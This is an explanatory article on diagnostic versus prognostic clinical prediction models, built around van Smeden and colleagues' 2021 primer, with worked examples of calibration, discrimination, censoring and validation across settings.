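# Maarten van Smeden on diagnostic and prognostic clinical prediction models

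## What does the 2021 paper say, and what is a clinical prediction model?

A clinical prediction model is a formula or algorithm that combines several facts about a person into a probability of a health outcome. A diagnostic model estimates the probability that a condition is present when someone uses the model, while a prognostic model estimates the probability that a health state will occur within a stated future period. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models for individual prognosis or diagnosis*, a guideline for people who review such models, gives an example of each. The Wells score is a diagnostic model that estimates the risk that a hospital patient with a suspected deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot that usually forms in the leg, has one. QRISK3 is a prognostic model that estimates the risk that a person will develop cardiovascular disease within ten years.

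In April 2021 the medical statistician Maarten van Smeden and four colleagues published a short primer on diagnostic and prognostic clinical prediction models. The difference between the two is less obvious when the model is software that displays "risk: 20%" and the doctor has to know what the 20% is a risk of.

### What goes in and what comes out

Statisticians call a model's inputs predictors, and almost any measurable fact can serve as one, such as age, a symptom, a laboratory value or an image. Machine-learning researchers call a predictor a "feature", and they call what statisticians know as the outcome a "label" or "target". The glossary of the *TRIPOD+AI statement* by Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024) lists these synonyms together, which helps because both groups now build the same kind of tool.

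Doctors already combine symptoms and test results in their heads. A model does it with explicit weights, as Collins, Reitsma and colleagues explained in *Transparent reporting of a multivariable prediction model for individual prognosis or diagnosis* (2015). For yes-or-no outcomes the usual technique is logistic regression, which has this form:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the probability of the outcome, each x is a predictor, b₀ is a starting value, and the other b's are weights. Researchers estimate all the b's from past patients' records. In an invented model for leg clots, b₀ is −3, a swollen calf adds 1.5, and recent surgery adds 1. A patient with neither has a sum of −3, which converts to a probability of about 5%, while a patient with both has a sum of −0.5, which converts to about 38%.

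Whether the model is diagnostic or prognostic depends on the outcome that the researchers recorded when they estimated the weights. The invented model is diagnostic if they recorded whether a scan found a clot that day, and prognostic if they recorded whether the patient developed one over the next three months. The equation could look exactly the same in both cases. Collins and colleagues mention logistic regression as the common choice both for "disease absent or present" and for death within 30 days. A neural network often has no simple equation to print, and sometimes even its list of predictors is unclear.

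Diagnostic and prognostic probabilities lead to different decisions. A doctor can use a diagnostic probability to decide whether to order further tests, start treatment straight away, or reassure the patient that a serious cause is unlikely. For example, a 20% chance of a clot in the leg is a reason to order a scan today. A prognostic probability helps with planning lifestyle changes, preventive drugs, and how closely to follow the patient, so a 20% chance of heart disease within ten years is a reason to talk about prevention.

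Most published models are never used to inform clinical decisions. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) count more than 400 models for diagnosing chronic obstructive pulmonary disease and more than 300 for predicting cardiovascular disease, but say that very few models are in routine use. In a 2026 book on building such models, Smits, van Kuijk and Wynants attribute this to weak methods and, just as often, to developers who never made sure that the model met a real clinical need.

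### Ranking people and getting the number right

Researchers judge a model's probabilities on two properties, and a model can do well on one and badly on the other.

Discrimination is how well a model gives higher risks to people with the outcome than to people without it. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which can be calculated by counting pairs of patients. Suppose five patients come in with swollen legs. Two have a clot, and the model gave them risks of 40% and 15%. The other three don't, and the model gave them 20%, 10% and 5%. There are six possible pairs of one patient with a clot and one without. The patient with the clot has the higher risk in every pair except the one with risks of 15% and 20%, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Perfect ranking scores 1 and random ranking scores 0.5 on average. According to Collins and colleagues,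 what counts as a good value depends on the context.

Calibration is how closely the predicted risks match the observed frequency of the outcome. If a model gives 100 patients a predicted risk of 10% each, about 10 of them should have the outcome or go on to develop it. If only 5 do, the model overstates the risk in that group by a factor of two. The AUROC doesn't measure this, because it depends only on the order of the predicted risks. If all five risks in the swollen-leg example were halved, the AUROC would still be 0.83, but the predicted risk for the patient at 40% would fall to 20%, and a doctor might well treat her differently.

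Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) show in *Calibration* why this matters in practice, using two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk. An earlier study had tested both on 2 million patients in the United Kingdom. The models ranked patients about equally well, with an AUROC of 0.771 for QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham, but QRISK2-2011 was well calibrated and NICE Framingham overestimated risk. At the traditional threshold of 20% for offering an intervention, QRISK2-2011 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and NICE Framingham would select 206. A health service that chose the model with the higher AUROC would therefore have picked the worse one and treated nearly twice as many men.

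Despite this, researchers report calibration much less often than discrimination. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a 2026 review of risk scores in cardiac surgery, describes calibration as the performance measure that studies of machine-learning models most often omit.

### The primer

Van Smeden, Johannes Reitsma, Richard Riley, Gary Collins and Karel Moons published *Clinical prediction models: diagnosis versus prognosis* in the *Journal of Clinical Epidemiology* in 2021. It is four pages long, and PubMed, an index of medical literature, lists it as a letter.

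The authors define diagnostic prediction models as those that aim to calculate a person's risk of already having a disease, and prognostic models as those that aim to calculate the risk of particular health states occurring in the future. They also discuss basic terminology, some of the inherent challenges, and the need both to validate a model's predictive performance and to evaluate its impact on care. They see the models' purpose as informing professionals, patients and relatives about risks so that they can make better decisions, preferably together.

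The word "already" matters in the diagnostic definition because the patient either has the clot or doesn't when the doctor uses the model, and a good enough test (the reference standard) could in principle settle which. No test can settle a prognostic question at that point, because the outcome hasn't happened yet and may depend on what the doctor does next. The prognostic definition is also broader, since "health states" includes death, recovery and complications as well as new disease. The abstract doesn't specify how far ahead "the future" reaches, but any actual prognostic model has to fix a period (its prediction horizon), because without one everyone's risk of dying is 100%.

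UMC Utrecht's profile page *Maarten van Smeden* describes him as an associate professor who heads the methodology research programme at the hospital's Julius Center and focuses particularly on how researchers develop, validate and implement prediction models. He is also one of the two directors of UMC Utrecht's *AI Methods Lab*. During the pandemic, he and Laure Wynants led an international team that examined how reliable covid-19 prediction models were, according to Utrecht University's page *Dr. Maarten van Smeden*. Researchers published at least 731 studies of diagnostic and prognostic covid-19 models in the first twelve months of the pandemic, according to the *TRIPOD+AI statement*.

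### An older distinction

Three of the primer's five authors had published this distinction before 2021. In 2014 Moons, Reitsma and Collins helped write the CHARMS checklist, which helps researchers collect and appraise all the existing models on a topic. The checklist starts with seven items for framing such a review, and the first is whether the review covers prognostic or diagnostic models. Moons, de Groot and colleagues (2014), in *Critical Appraisal and Data Extraction for Systematic Reviews of Prediction Modelling Studies*, tell reviewers to decide this "at the outset". A later item, the time span of the prediction, applies only to prognostic models.

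One of their examples, a set of 43 models for "prevalent and incident type 2 diabetes", shows why the question comes first. Prevalent diabetes is diabetes that a person already has, perhaps without knowing it, and incident diabetes is diabetes that a person will develop later. Two "diabetes risk models" could therefore give the same person different numbers, and both could be correct. A reviewer who pooled all 43 models without sorting them would be averaging estimates of current and future diabetes.

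The next year the same three, with Douglas Altman, published the TRIPOD statement, a checklist of what researchers should report when they develop or test a prediction model. In it, Collins and colleagues describe diagnostic prediction as "in principle" cross-sectional, relating predictors to a disease at the same point in time, and prognostic prediction as longitudinal, relating predictors now to a later event. They say "in principle" because in real studies some time often passes between measuring the predictors and carrying out the test that settles the diagnosis. Ideally that gap is as short as possible and nobody starts treatment during it. The 2024 version, which van Smeden co-authored, replaces the 2015 checklist and extends it to machine learning, but keeps the distinction between diagnostic and prognostic models.

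The primer mainly made the distinction between diagnosis and prognosis easier to learn. CHARMS, which is for people who review models, and TRIPOD, which is for people who report them, both treat the distinction as a preliminary. The 2021 paper puts it in the title and devotes four pages to explaining it to beginners. The contribution is modest, since the abstract doesn't point to any new data or method, but it is useful because later authors needed something short to cite when they explained the distinction to doctors and data scientists.

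### Two meanings of "prediction"

In statistics and machine learning, to predict is to estimate an unknown value from known ones, whether the unknown lies in the past, present or future. "Diagnostic prediction" sounds like a contradiction because in ordinary speech a prediction is about the future. In *Methodological guidance on clinical prediction models in mental health research*, Costa, de Sousa and colleagues (2026) explain to psychologists and psychiatrists that the unknown outcome may simply be a characteristic that nobody has observed yet. They cite the 2021 primer for the point that medicine calls the assessment of a patient's current unknown status "diagnostic".

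*Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine*, a recent guide for cardiologists by Basile, Villaschi and colleagues (2026), uses "predict" in the machine-learning sense. It describes supervised learning, the most common approach in the field, as learning to predict outputs for data that the algorithm has not seen before. Its examples are identifying heart failure on an ultrasound scan of the heart and estimating the calcium in the coronary arteries from a CT scan. Both concern the patient's present condition rather than a future event. "AI predicts heart failure" can therefore mean that the software recognises heart failure in people who have it, or that it picks out people who will get it. Medical usage adds to the confusion because people also commonly say "prognostic model" for prediction models in general, as the 2015 TRIPOD authors noted.

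Costa and colleagues illustrate the difference with depression in pregnancy, using survey data from 5,372 pregnant women in 13 countries. A prognostic model would be used at the beginning of pregnancy to find women at high risk of becoming depressed, so that prevention could start. A diagnostic model would find women who are depressed now and need treatment. The choice affects which predictors the model may include. The most informative predictor in the data was a score for anxiety symptoms, but the women's anxiety and depression were measured at the same time. Costa and colleagues therefore accept the anxiety score for a diagnostic model and rule it out for a prognostic one.

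Their example fits their lesson a little awkwardly, though, because the survey was cross-sectional. It measured depression at the same time as social support and the other predictors they kept. Restricting the model to 15 predictors that a clinic could know early in pregnancy makes it usable at that point, but the weights still reflect which women had symptoms when they answered the survey, not which women later developed them. By the 2015 TRIPOD criterion, the model has a prognostic aim but uses a cross-sectional relationship. The two kinds of model seem easy to confuse, even for people explaining the difference.

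### From the primer to AI models

The primer's abstract doesn't mention artificial intelligence. Van Smeden and ten co-authors, including Moons, made that connection in *Critical appraisal of artificial intelligence-based prediction models for cardiovascular disease* (van Smeden, Heinze and colleagues, 2022), published in the *European Heart Journal*. The paper opens with the two categories and cites the primer for them, but adds "a specific time period" to the prognostic definition. Of the applications it mentions, software that detects abnormal heart rhythms in an electrocardiogram is diagnostic, and a model that predicts death among patients who receive a pacemaker-like treatment for heart failure is prognostic.

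The article gives cardiologists and researchers twelve questions to ask about an AI-based prediction model, with the reasons for each. Its stated aim is to help medical professionals distinguish models that can add value to patient care from those that can't. The first question is whether the problem needs AI at all, which is reasonable in a field that already had over 360 cardiovascular models for the general population alone. Van Smeden and colleagues also say that many of the questions may be just as relevant to models built without AI.

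## How do timing, outcome and study design differ?

A man arrives at an emergency department with chest pain, and the doctor has to decide whether he is having a heart attack. A woman who feels fine asks her family doctor at a check-up whether she will have one in the next ten years. A model could help with either question, and some predictors, such as age and smoking, would be the same. But the researchers who build the two models have to study different people and use different methods to find out who had the outcome.

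| | Heart attack now (diagnostic) | Heart attack within ten years (prognostic) |
|---|---|---|
| People to study | Patients whose chest pain might be a heart attack | Adults who have never had a heart attack |
| Moment of prediction | After the first examination, electrocardiogram and blood test | At the check-up |
| Permitted predictors | Age, smoking, type of pain, first test results | Age, smoking, blood pressure and cholesterol on that day |
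| Forbidden predictors | Later blood tests, scans of the heart's arteries | Anything later, such as a new diagnosis of diabetes |
| Outcome | A heart attack already under way | A first heart attack during the next ten years |
| How researchers establish it | Specialists review all later tests against an agreed definition | Hospital records and death certificates |

The moment of prediction is the point in care at which a model is meant to be used. Developers choose this point, and they can only use predictors that are available by then. For example, a diagnostic model for ambulance crews can't include a blood test done in hospital.

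### Information from after the prediction

Question 4 of the twelve in the 2022 article is whether the moment of prediction is clear and fits the timing of the predictors. Van Smeden and colleagues describe a model that fails this test. Its developers wanted to predict, before patients received a new heart valve through a catheter, which of them would die in hospital. But the predictors included complications that arise after the procedure, such as kidney injury, sepsis and cardiac arrest. Doctors can't know beforehand who will have these, so they can't use the model as intended. If they entered "no" for every complication, the model would give each patient the risk of someone whose procedure went smoothly. Accuracy on past records would also be little evidence that the model is useful, because deaths in hospital often begin with a cardiac arrest.

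In a diagnostic model, any disease is already present when the doctor measures the predictors, so van Smeden and colleagues want researchers to measure them before anyone knows the true disease status. Suppose a doctor describes the man's chest pain after seeing a scan of his blocked artery. She may well call the pain "typical of the heart" because of the scan, and a model that uses her description would then be using information from the diagnosis to predict it. This is a form of label leakage, in which a model includes information that already reveals the outcome or a clinician's suspicion of it.

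*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) turns these rules into standard questions for appraising prediction model studies. Users check whether the researchers assessed the predictors without knowing the outcome, and whether every predictor would be available when someone used the model. The five people who wrote the 2021 primer all worked on the tool.

Measuring a predictor two or three weeks late can change how well a model appears to predict. Whittle, Royle and colleagues (2017), in *Prognosis research ideally should measure time-varying predictors at their intended moment*, studied two groups of English patients, 296 in one and 756 in the other, who had seen a family doctor about joint or muscle pain. The doctor recorded each patient's pain from 0 to 10 during the visit. The patients then answered the same question in a questionnaire, which they typically returned 17 days after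 the visit in the smaller group and 21 days after in the larger. Whittle and colleagues used each score, along with age, sex and doctor's practice, to predict which patients would not have improved after six months. The AUROC was 0.57 with the doctor's score and 0.69 with the questionnaire score in the smaller group, and 0.66 and 0.72 in the larger.

The questionnaire worked better because recovery had already begun. In the smaller group, the scores of patients who would be better at six months had dropped by 1.1 points on average when they filled it in, while the other patients' scores had worsened slightly. A researcher who had only the questionnaires would have reported an AUROC of 0.69 for a model that doctors would use on the day of the visit, when the AUROC was closer to 0.57. Timing may not explain the whole gap, since patients may also give a different number at home than to a doctor.

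### Establishing who has the disease

Researchers judge a diagnostic model against a reference standard, the best available method for determining whether a patient has the disease. Question 5 of the 2022 article is whether that method is reliable, replicable and independent of the predictors. Many conditions have no perfect standard. Van Smeden and colleagues give as examples a type of heart failure in which the heart still pumps out a normal share of its blood, and heart attacks recorded in routine healthcare databases.

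A flawed standard changes the model's probabilities. Suppose 100 patients have a true risk of 50%, and 50 of them are having a heart attack. If the standard misses one true case in five at random and gives no false positives, 40 of the 100 get the label "heart attack", and a model that fits those labels will give such patients a risk of 40%. Every other risk also falls by a fifth, so a true risk of 10% becomes 8%. Checking calibration against the same standard won't reveal the error, because the researchers will again observe 40%.

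Missed diagnoses do less harm when they are random. If the reference standard mostly misses small heart attacks, the model will underestimate the risk for patients who have them, and scaling all the risks up by a quarter won't fix that.

One remedy is to have an expert or a panel judge each patient. Van Smeden and colleagues ask researchers who do this to report how experienced the experts were, how many judged each case, what information they had and how they settled disagreements. They also say the experts should generally not know the patient's predictor values, because that knowledge can sway their judgement and make the predictors look more informative than they are. Blinding matters little when the outcome is death from any cause, because that outcome doesn't depend on the experts' opinion.

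Chest pain shows how hard it can be to keep the outcome independent of the predictors. The agreed definition of a heart attack relies on troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. If the first troponin result is a predictor and the panel deciding the diagnosis also uses it, the model is partly predicting one of its own inputs. But the panel's diagnoses get worse if it ignores troponin. Zou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) say in *PROBAST+AI*, a guide to the tool for Chinese readers, that a study should fail the question on independence if the researchers used predictors to define the outcome. That is a sensible default, though for heart attacks I expect most researchers would accept some overlap and report it.

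Researchers are advised to use blinding, but evidence on how much it matters is limited. Fierenz, Akacha and colleagues (2025), in *The Estimand Framework in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, warn that a test will look too accurate if researchers ignore cases in which the assessor accidentally learned the other result. Ban, Emparanza and colleagues (2016), in *Design Characteristics Influence Performance of Clinical Prediction Rules in Validation*, examined 287 studies that tested existing prediction rules on patients. They couldn't estimate the effect of blinding because 72% of the studies didn't clearly report it. They note that earlier reviews of diagnostic tests had found no significant effect.

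Ban and colleagues did find a clear difference in measured performance when researchers used one reference standard for some patients and another for the rest. Suppose only patients with a high predicted risk get a scan, and the others get a phone call a month later. The call will miss some mild heart attacks, and each missed one will count as a correct prediction. The diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result in people with the outcome divided by the odds in people without it, was about twice as high in studies with mixed standards (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 3.1). For a rule that correctly classifies 80% of people with the outcome and 80% of those without it, doubling the ratio is like raising both figures to 85%. All the studies with mixed standards concerned diagnostic rules.

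The reference standard also has to be applied soon after the predictors are measured, and before treatment if possible, as TRIPOD advised in 2015. If an ambulance crew gives the man a clot-dissolving drug, a scan an hour later may show an open artery, and the panel may wrongly conclude that he had no heart attack.

### Following people to the horizon

For the woman at the check-up, the outcome is usually easier to recognise, because hospitals record most heart attacks, but researchers have to wait for it. Van Smeden and colleagues ask that follow-up match the model's prediction horizon. A ten-year model therefore relies on some people who entered the study at least ten years earlier, when treatment may have been different.

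Many study participants are censored, meaning that their follow-up ends before they have had the outcome or reached the horizon. Suppose researchers set out to follow 1,000 people for two years, and 100 have a heart attack in the first year. Then 200 others move away, and the researchers lose track of them. Of the remaining 700, 70 have a heart attack in the second year.

The naive two-year risk is 170 out of 1,000, or 17%, which is too low because it counts the 200 people who left as having no heart attack after leaving. Excluding them gives 170 out of 800, or 21%, which is too high because it omits their first year without a heart attack. The better method calculates the risk for each year separately. In both years, 10% of the people under observation had a heart attack, so the chance of avoiding one in both years is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the two-year risk is 1 − 0.81 = 19%.

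Survival analysis does the same thing with finer time steps. Collins and colleagues describe Cox regression, a survival method, as the usual choice for long-term outcomes such as ten-year risk. Survival analysis still assumes that the people who left had the same risk as similar people who stayed. If they left because they were too ill to attend, the 19% estimate is too low.

A competing event prevents the predicted outcome from occurring. Suppose the 200 people in the example had died of cancer instead of moving away. The correct risk would then be 17%, because 170 of the 1,000 people had a heart attack within two years and those who died of cancer no longer could. The 19% would be the risk if nobody died of cancer. Researchers therefore have to record why each person's follow-up ended. If they treat deaths from other causes as ordinary censoring, a model for elderly people, many of whom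 die of such causes, can be badly wrong.

### Treatment during follow-up

Treatment complicates the prognostic question further. If the woman's doctor prescribes a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, her risk falls. Statins also lowered the risk of many people in the data researchers use to build the model, so it is unclear whether the model's 10% is her risk with or without a statin.

Van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction meets causal inference*, argue that "risk" can mean at least four things when treatment may start during follow-up, and that developers should choose one in advance. They illustrate this with 2,045 Dutch patients who started dialysis between 1997 and 2007. During follow-up, 749 received a kidney transplant and 1,470 died, 248 of them after a transplant. For a 50-year-old who starts haemodialysis, in which a machine filters the blood, the same data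 give four different answers:

| Risk over the next ten years | How a transplant counts | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Dying if nobody received a transplant | It never happens | 59–62% |
| Dying, with transplants as usual | It is part of normal care, and later deaths count | 43% |
| Dying before receiving a transplant | It ends the count, like a competing event | 34% |
| Either dying or receiving a transplant | It counts as the outcome | 95% |

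The model has only two predictors, age and type of dialysis, and van Geloven and colleagues don't intend it for clinical use. But the same patient could be told 34% or 62%, and would probably feel very differently about their future depending on which figure they heard.

The same issue arises with the QRISK3 cardiovascular model, whose developers started with people who weren't taking statins and ignored any they began later. The model therefore estimates risk under the prescribing that was usual at the time. A doctor who reads the result as the risk without treatment will underestimate how much the patient would benefit from a statin, and may not prescribe one. According to van Geloven and colleagues, only the risk without treatment can properly inform the decision to start that treatment. The other three kinds of risk depend on doctors continuing to treat people as they did in the original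 data, so the predictions become less accurate if the model changes doctors' decisions.

The risk without treatment is the hardest to estimate. The simplest method censors people when treatment starts, which assumes that treated and untreated people would have fared alike without treatment, after allowing for the predictors in the model. This assumption is often implausible. For instance, if surgeons prefer healthier patients for transplants, the people who remain on dialysis are sicker than average, so the estimated risk is too high. More elaborate methods use repeated measurements of patients' health to correct for this, but they work only if researchers measured whatever influenced the doctors' decisions, which researchers can't verify from the data.

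Developers rarely explain which risk they mean. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review that found 16 models of time to death on dialysis. For five models, the developers censored patients at transplantation without explaining how this affected the meaning of the risk. For three they counted deaths after transplantation, for three they excluded patients who received transplants, and for the other five they didn't say how they handled transplants.

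Diagnostic models mostly don't have this problem, because later treatment cannot change whether the man was having a heart attack when he arrived. But treatment given before the reference standard could affect its result.

### Choosing whom to study

The natural design for the diagnostic question is a cross-sectional study. Researchers enrol patients whose doctors suspect a heart attack, before anyone knows who is having one, and apply the reference standard to all of them. The prognostic question needs a cohort study, in which researchers start with people who don't have the outcome and follow them until the prediction horizon.

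A case-control study that compares 500 patients with confirmed heart attacks to 500 healthy volunteers is a shortcut that makes a diagnostic model look more accurate than it is. Chest pain alone would separate the two groups almost perfectly, but everyone in the emergency department study has chest pain, and the model has to distinguish a heart attack from heartburn or a panic attack. Van Smeden and colleagues warn about healthy controls for this reason, and also about including too many patients with advanced disease, who are easier to classify.

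The shortcut also makes the predicted probabilities wrong. Half the people in this study have had a heart attack because the researchers chose that proportion, so an uncorrected model will give risks that average 50%. If they had instead included every patient with a heart attack and one in ten of the other patients with chest pain, they could count each of those other patients ten times to recover the right proportion. Weighting can't correct for the use of healthy volunteers, because they don't represent patients with chest pain from other causes, such as heartburn.

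Ban and colleagues found that case-control studies had a diagnostic odds ratio 2.2 times as high as other studies, after adjusting for other design features. For the rule that correctly classifies 80% of each group, that is like raising the figure to about 86%. The confidence interval runs from 1.2 to 4.3, so the true effect could be small or very large. They counted any study that applied the rule after establishing the outcome as case-control, and many such studies would not have included healthy volunteers.

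Studies of diagnostic rules used this design more often (21.6%) than studies of prognostic rules (4.8%). Half of the prognostic studies relied on data collected before the study was planned, compared with about 17% of the diagnostic studies. These figures are now mainly of historical interest because Ban and colleagues drew on reviews published between 2006 and 2010.

Newer counts exist, but they are hard to compare:

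- *A systematic review of clinical health conditions predicted by machine learning* covers 106 studies in primary care, of which 29 were case-control and only 3 cross-sectional. It classes 82 as diagnostic, but 62 of those concerned incident disease, which would normally make them prognostic under the primer's definitions.
- *Sample size requirements are not being considered in studies developing prediction models* covers 119 models from 2020, 74% of them prognostic. Only 4.2% came from case-control studies and 3.4% from cross-sectional ones, but 63% came under the heading "existing data", which could hide either design.
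- *Machine and Deep Learning for the Diagnosis, Prognosis, and Treatment*, a review of AI for cervical cancer, found that 76% of studies were cross-sectional and a single one was case-control. About one in nine of the cross-sectional studies was for a prognostic model, which is a poor match.

My reading is that case-control designs remain common in some fields, while nobody has properly updated the 2016 comparison between diagnosis and prognosis.

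PROBAST+AI has the same questions for diagnostic and prognostic models, 16 about development and 18 about evaluation, but the right answers can differ. According to Zou and colleagues, a cross-sectional design is acceptable for a diagnostic model and a prospective cohort for a prognostic one. Data from a randomised trial can also serve for prognosis if the model includes the treatment as a predictor. Case-control data are unsuitable for either kind unless researchers reweight them, and a diagnostic study is unrepresentative if it excludes patients who are hard to diagnose. The right interval between predictors and outcome also differs, since ten years suits the woman at the check-up but is far too long for the man with chest pain.

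Zou and colleagues add that existing datasets and routine care records usually fail the design question because they weren't collected to build a prediction model. By that standard, a large share of recent studies would fail. However, Zou and colleagues didn't help develop the tool, and they acknowledge that some of their interpretations may be subjective. Moons and colleagues are more lenient about the consequences of failing a question, saying that one "no" doesn't automatically mean a bad rating for that part of the study.

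## Why must the two kinds be validated differently?

A model nearly always appears to perform well on the patients used to develop it, because its weights partly fit the quirks of those patients. Internal validation corrects for this by estimating how the model would perform on new patients from the same population. External validation tests the finished model on people from another period, place or setting. Diagnostic and prognostic models need both, but there are reasons to expect that in a new setting a diagnostic model will give inaccurate probabilities and a prognostic model will rank patients less accurately by risk.

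### Testing on new patients

Question 7 of the 2022 article is whether the researchers avoided overestimating the model's performance. Van Smeden and colleagues recommend cross-validation as one method of internal validation. Researchers might split their data into ten parts, build the model on nine, test it on the tenth, and repeat until each part has been used for testing. They have to redo every step of building the model each time, including the choice of predictors, or the test patients will already have influenced it.

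AI developers often test a model on a randomly held-back part of their data. People commonly mistake this for external validation, but the held-back patients come from the same hospitals and years as the rest. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes how much such a test can miss. A neural network for recognising hip fractures on X-rays had an AUROC of 0.78 on a random held-back set. The AUROC fell to 0.67 when its researchers matched patients with and without fractures on age, sex, pain and similar characteristics. It fell to 0.52, close to guessing, when they also matched on factors such as scanner model and the priority of the X-ray order.

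External validation can be narrow or broad. In one narrow validation, researchers updated models that predict early death after a heart-valve procedure with 2013 to 2016 data from 13 Dutch heart centres, then tested them on patients at the same centres in 2017. A broad validation uses patients from another region, or even a different type of patient.

Van Smeden and colleagues call any external validation a "snapshot", because performance varies over time and place and no single study can settle whether a model works. A 2023 paper that van Smeden co-wrote explains that performance varies because patients differ between hospitals, staff measure the same predictor differently, and both patients and measurements change over the years. Collins and colleagues add that "validated" can wrongly sound like approval for clinical use, when many validated models perform poorly.

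Question 8 is whether the researchers looked beyond simple statistics. If 1% of patients have a disease, a model that predicts nobody has it is right 99% of the time. The AUROC avoids this problem but does not measure calibration, which van Smeden and colleagues describe as often the weakest link.

### Causes and effects

This advice is the same for diagnostic and prognostic models. In *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (2025), Wouter van Amsterdam, who works at the same Utrecht research centre as van Smeden, argues that validation results should depend on the kind of model. Case-mix is the make-up of the patients in a setting, in terms of their risk factors or how common the disease is.

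Diagnosis usually infers a cause from its effects, as when a doctor infers a heart attack from chest pain and an abnormal electrocardiogram. Heart attacks are more common among patients with chest pain at an acute cardiac centre than at a family practice, but a heart attack should produce much the same signs in both places.

Prognosis usually means predicting effects from their causes. For example, age and diabetes raise the risk of a later heart attack. A diabetes clinic sees far more people with diabetes than a family practice does, but a 60-year-old with diabetes should have about the same ten-year risk at either.

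Van Amsterdam turns this into two conditions. X stands for the predictors, Y for the outcome, and the vertical bar means "given".

- **P(X | Y) is stable.** People with the outcome have the same mix of predictor values in both settings, and so do people without it. Discrimination then stays the same.
- **P(Y | X) is stable.** People with the same predictor values have the same probability of the outcome in both settings. A well-calibrated model then stays well calibrated.

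The first condition protects the AUROC because the AUROC compares people who have the outcome with people who don't, however many there are of each. The second protects calibration because calibration concerns people with a given predicted risk, however many there are. But if the model was already wrong for some patients, its average error will grow in a setting with more of them.

A test might be positive in 80% of people with a disease (its sensitivity) and negative in 90% of people without it (its specificity). Among 1,000 patients in a hospital where 20% have the disease, 160 of the 200 with it would test positive, as would 80 of the 800 without it. A patient with a positive result therefore has a 160 in 240 chance of having the disease, or 67%. Among 1,000 patients in a family practice where 5% have it, 40 of the 50 with it would test positive, as would 95 of the 950 without it, so the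 chance is 40 in 135, or 30%. A model developed in the hospital would still predict 67% in the family practice. Its AUROC would be 0.85 in both places, because the AUROC of a yes-or-no test is the average of its sensitivity and specificity.

This kind of error is easy to repair. In a logistic regression, only the starting value b₀ has to change, in this case by −1.56. Van Amsterdam thinks a model that uses effects of the disease as predictors will probably need this recalibration every time it moves to a new setting, if its users care about the probabilities.

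Suppose that 30% of people with some risk factor have a heart attack within ten years, and 10% of people without it. A model that predicts those two risks is perfectly calibrated whether half the people have the risk factor or only a tenth do. But its AUROC is 0.66 in the first setting and 0.59 in the second, because in the second most people get the same predicted risk of 10%, so the model can't rank them. Of all the pairs of one person who has a heart attack and one who doesn't, 47% have the same predicted risk in the first setting and 71% in the second.

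A hospital that finds a lower AUROC for an imported prognostic model therefore shouldn't assume that the model is bad, since its patients may simply be more alike. Poor calibration would be more worrying. For a diagnostic model, a lower AUROC would be more worrying than poor calibration. Van Amsterdam also concludes that good results on both measures in a new setting are weaker evidence of robustness than a change in only one. If neither measure changed, the new patients were probably too similar to the old ones for the test to reveal much.

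### A test on cardiovascular models

Van Amsterdam tested the argument on real models, using an existing review of cardiovascular prediction models and the studies that externally validated them. The necessary information was available for 1,170 validations of 342 models. For each validation he calculated the relative change in AUROC above 0.5, so a fall from 0.80 to 0.74 counts as a loss of 20%. If the argument is right, these changes should vary more for prognostic models than for diagnostic ones.

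The variance of the changes was about 8.2 times as large for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 15.1). Variance is in squared units, so the changes were spread nearly three times as widely.

This evidence is encouraging but limited. Only 16 of the 1,170 validations were of diagnostic models, and those covered just 11 models. The review had no usable figures on calibration, so van Amsterdam couldn't test that part of the argument, which matters most for prognosis. He also warns that it may be too crude to treat every diagnostic model as predicting a cause from its effects, because many include causes such as age. Validations of the same model also aren't independent, and the comparison doesn't separate real changes in AUROC from chance variation in small studies.

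Some predictors are neither causes nor effects of the outcome. For example, yellow fingers predict lung cancer because smoking causes both. If smoking becomes less common, the risk of lung cancer among people with yellow fingers can change, and so can the frequency of yellow fingers among people with and without lung cancer. A model that relies on yellow fingers can therefore lose both calibration and discrimination.

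### When more than the case-mix changes

The best-documented failures of prognostic models often look like the opposite of what we would expect from van Amsterdam's argument. Van Calster and colleagues describe EuroSCORE, which estimates the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. Researchers followed its performance over 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland from 2001 to 2011. At the start, the average predicted risk was 5.6% and 4.1% of patients died. By the end, the average predicted risk had risen to 7.6%, while the death rate had fallen to 2.8%. The AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85, with no steady decline.

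The researchers suggested that surgery and aftercare had improved, and that surgeons may therefore have become willing to operate on more patients. If so, a patient with the same predictor values was safer in 2011 than in 2001, so P(Y | X) had changed. Van Amsterdam's definition of a change in case-mix excludes such changes, so EuroSCORE doesn't refute the mathematics. But it suggests that the condition for stable calibration is fragile in prognosis, because outcomes depend on treatment, which keeps changing.

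There are many similar cases. Models of kidney injury in American veterans' hospitals, built on patients from 2003, increasingly overestimated risk over the next nine years, while their AUROC stayed at about 0.75. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) reports that the calibration of models for patients with bowel cancer that had spread to the liver varied substantially between cohorts from different regions. Damen, Pajouheshnia and colleagues (2019) note in *Performance of the Framingham risk models and pooled cohort equations* that the most widely used American models of ten-year cardiovascular risk often need local adjustment.

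Diagnostic models don't always keep their discrimination either. Van Calster and colleagues cite a comparison of models for recognising ovarian cancer at 17 centres. The models' AUROCs ranged from 0.90 to 0.95 at specialist cancer centres, where 26% of the tumours were malignant, and from 0.85 to 0.93 at the other centres, where 10% were. One possible reason is that the cancers at specialist centres were more advanced and easier to recognise. If so, P(X | Y) changed along with the frequency of the disease. Van Amsterdam acknowledges that sensitivity and specificity often vary with how common a disease is.

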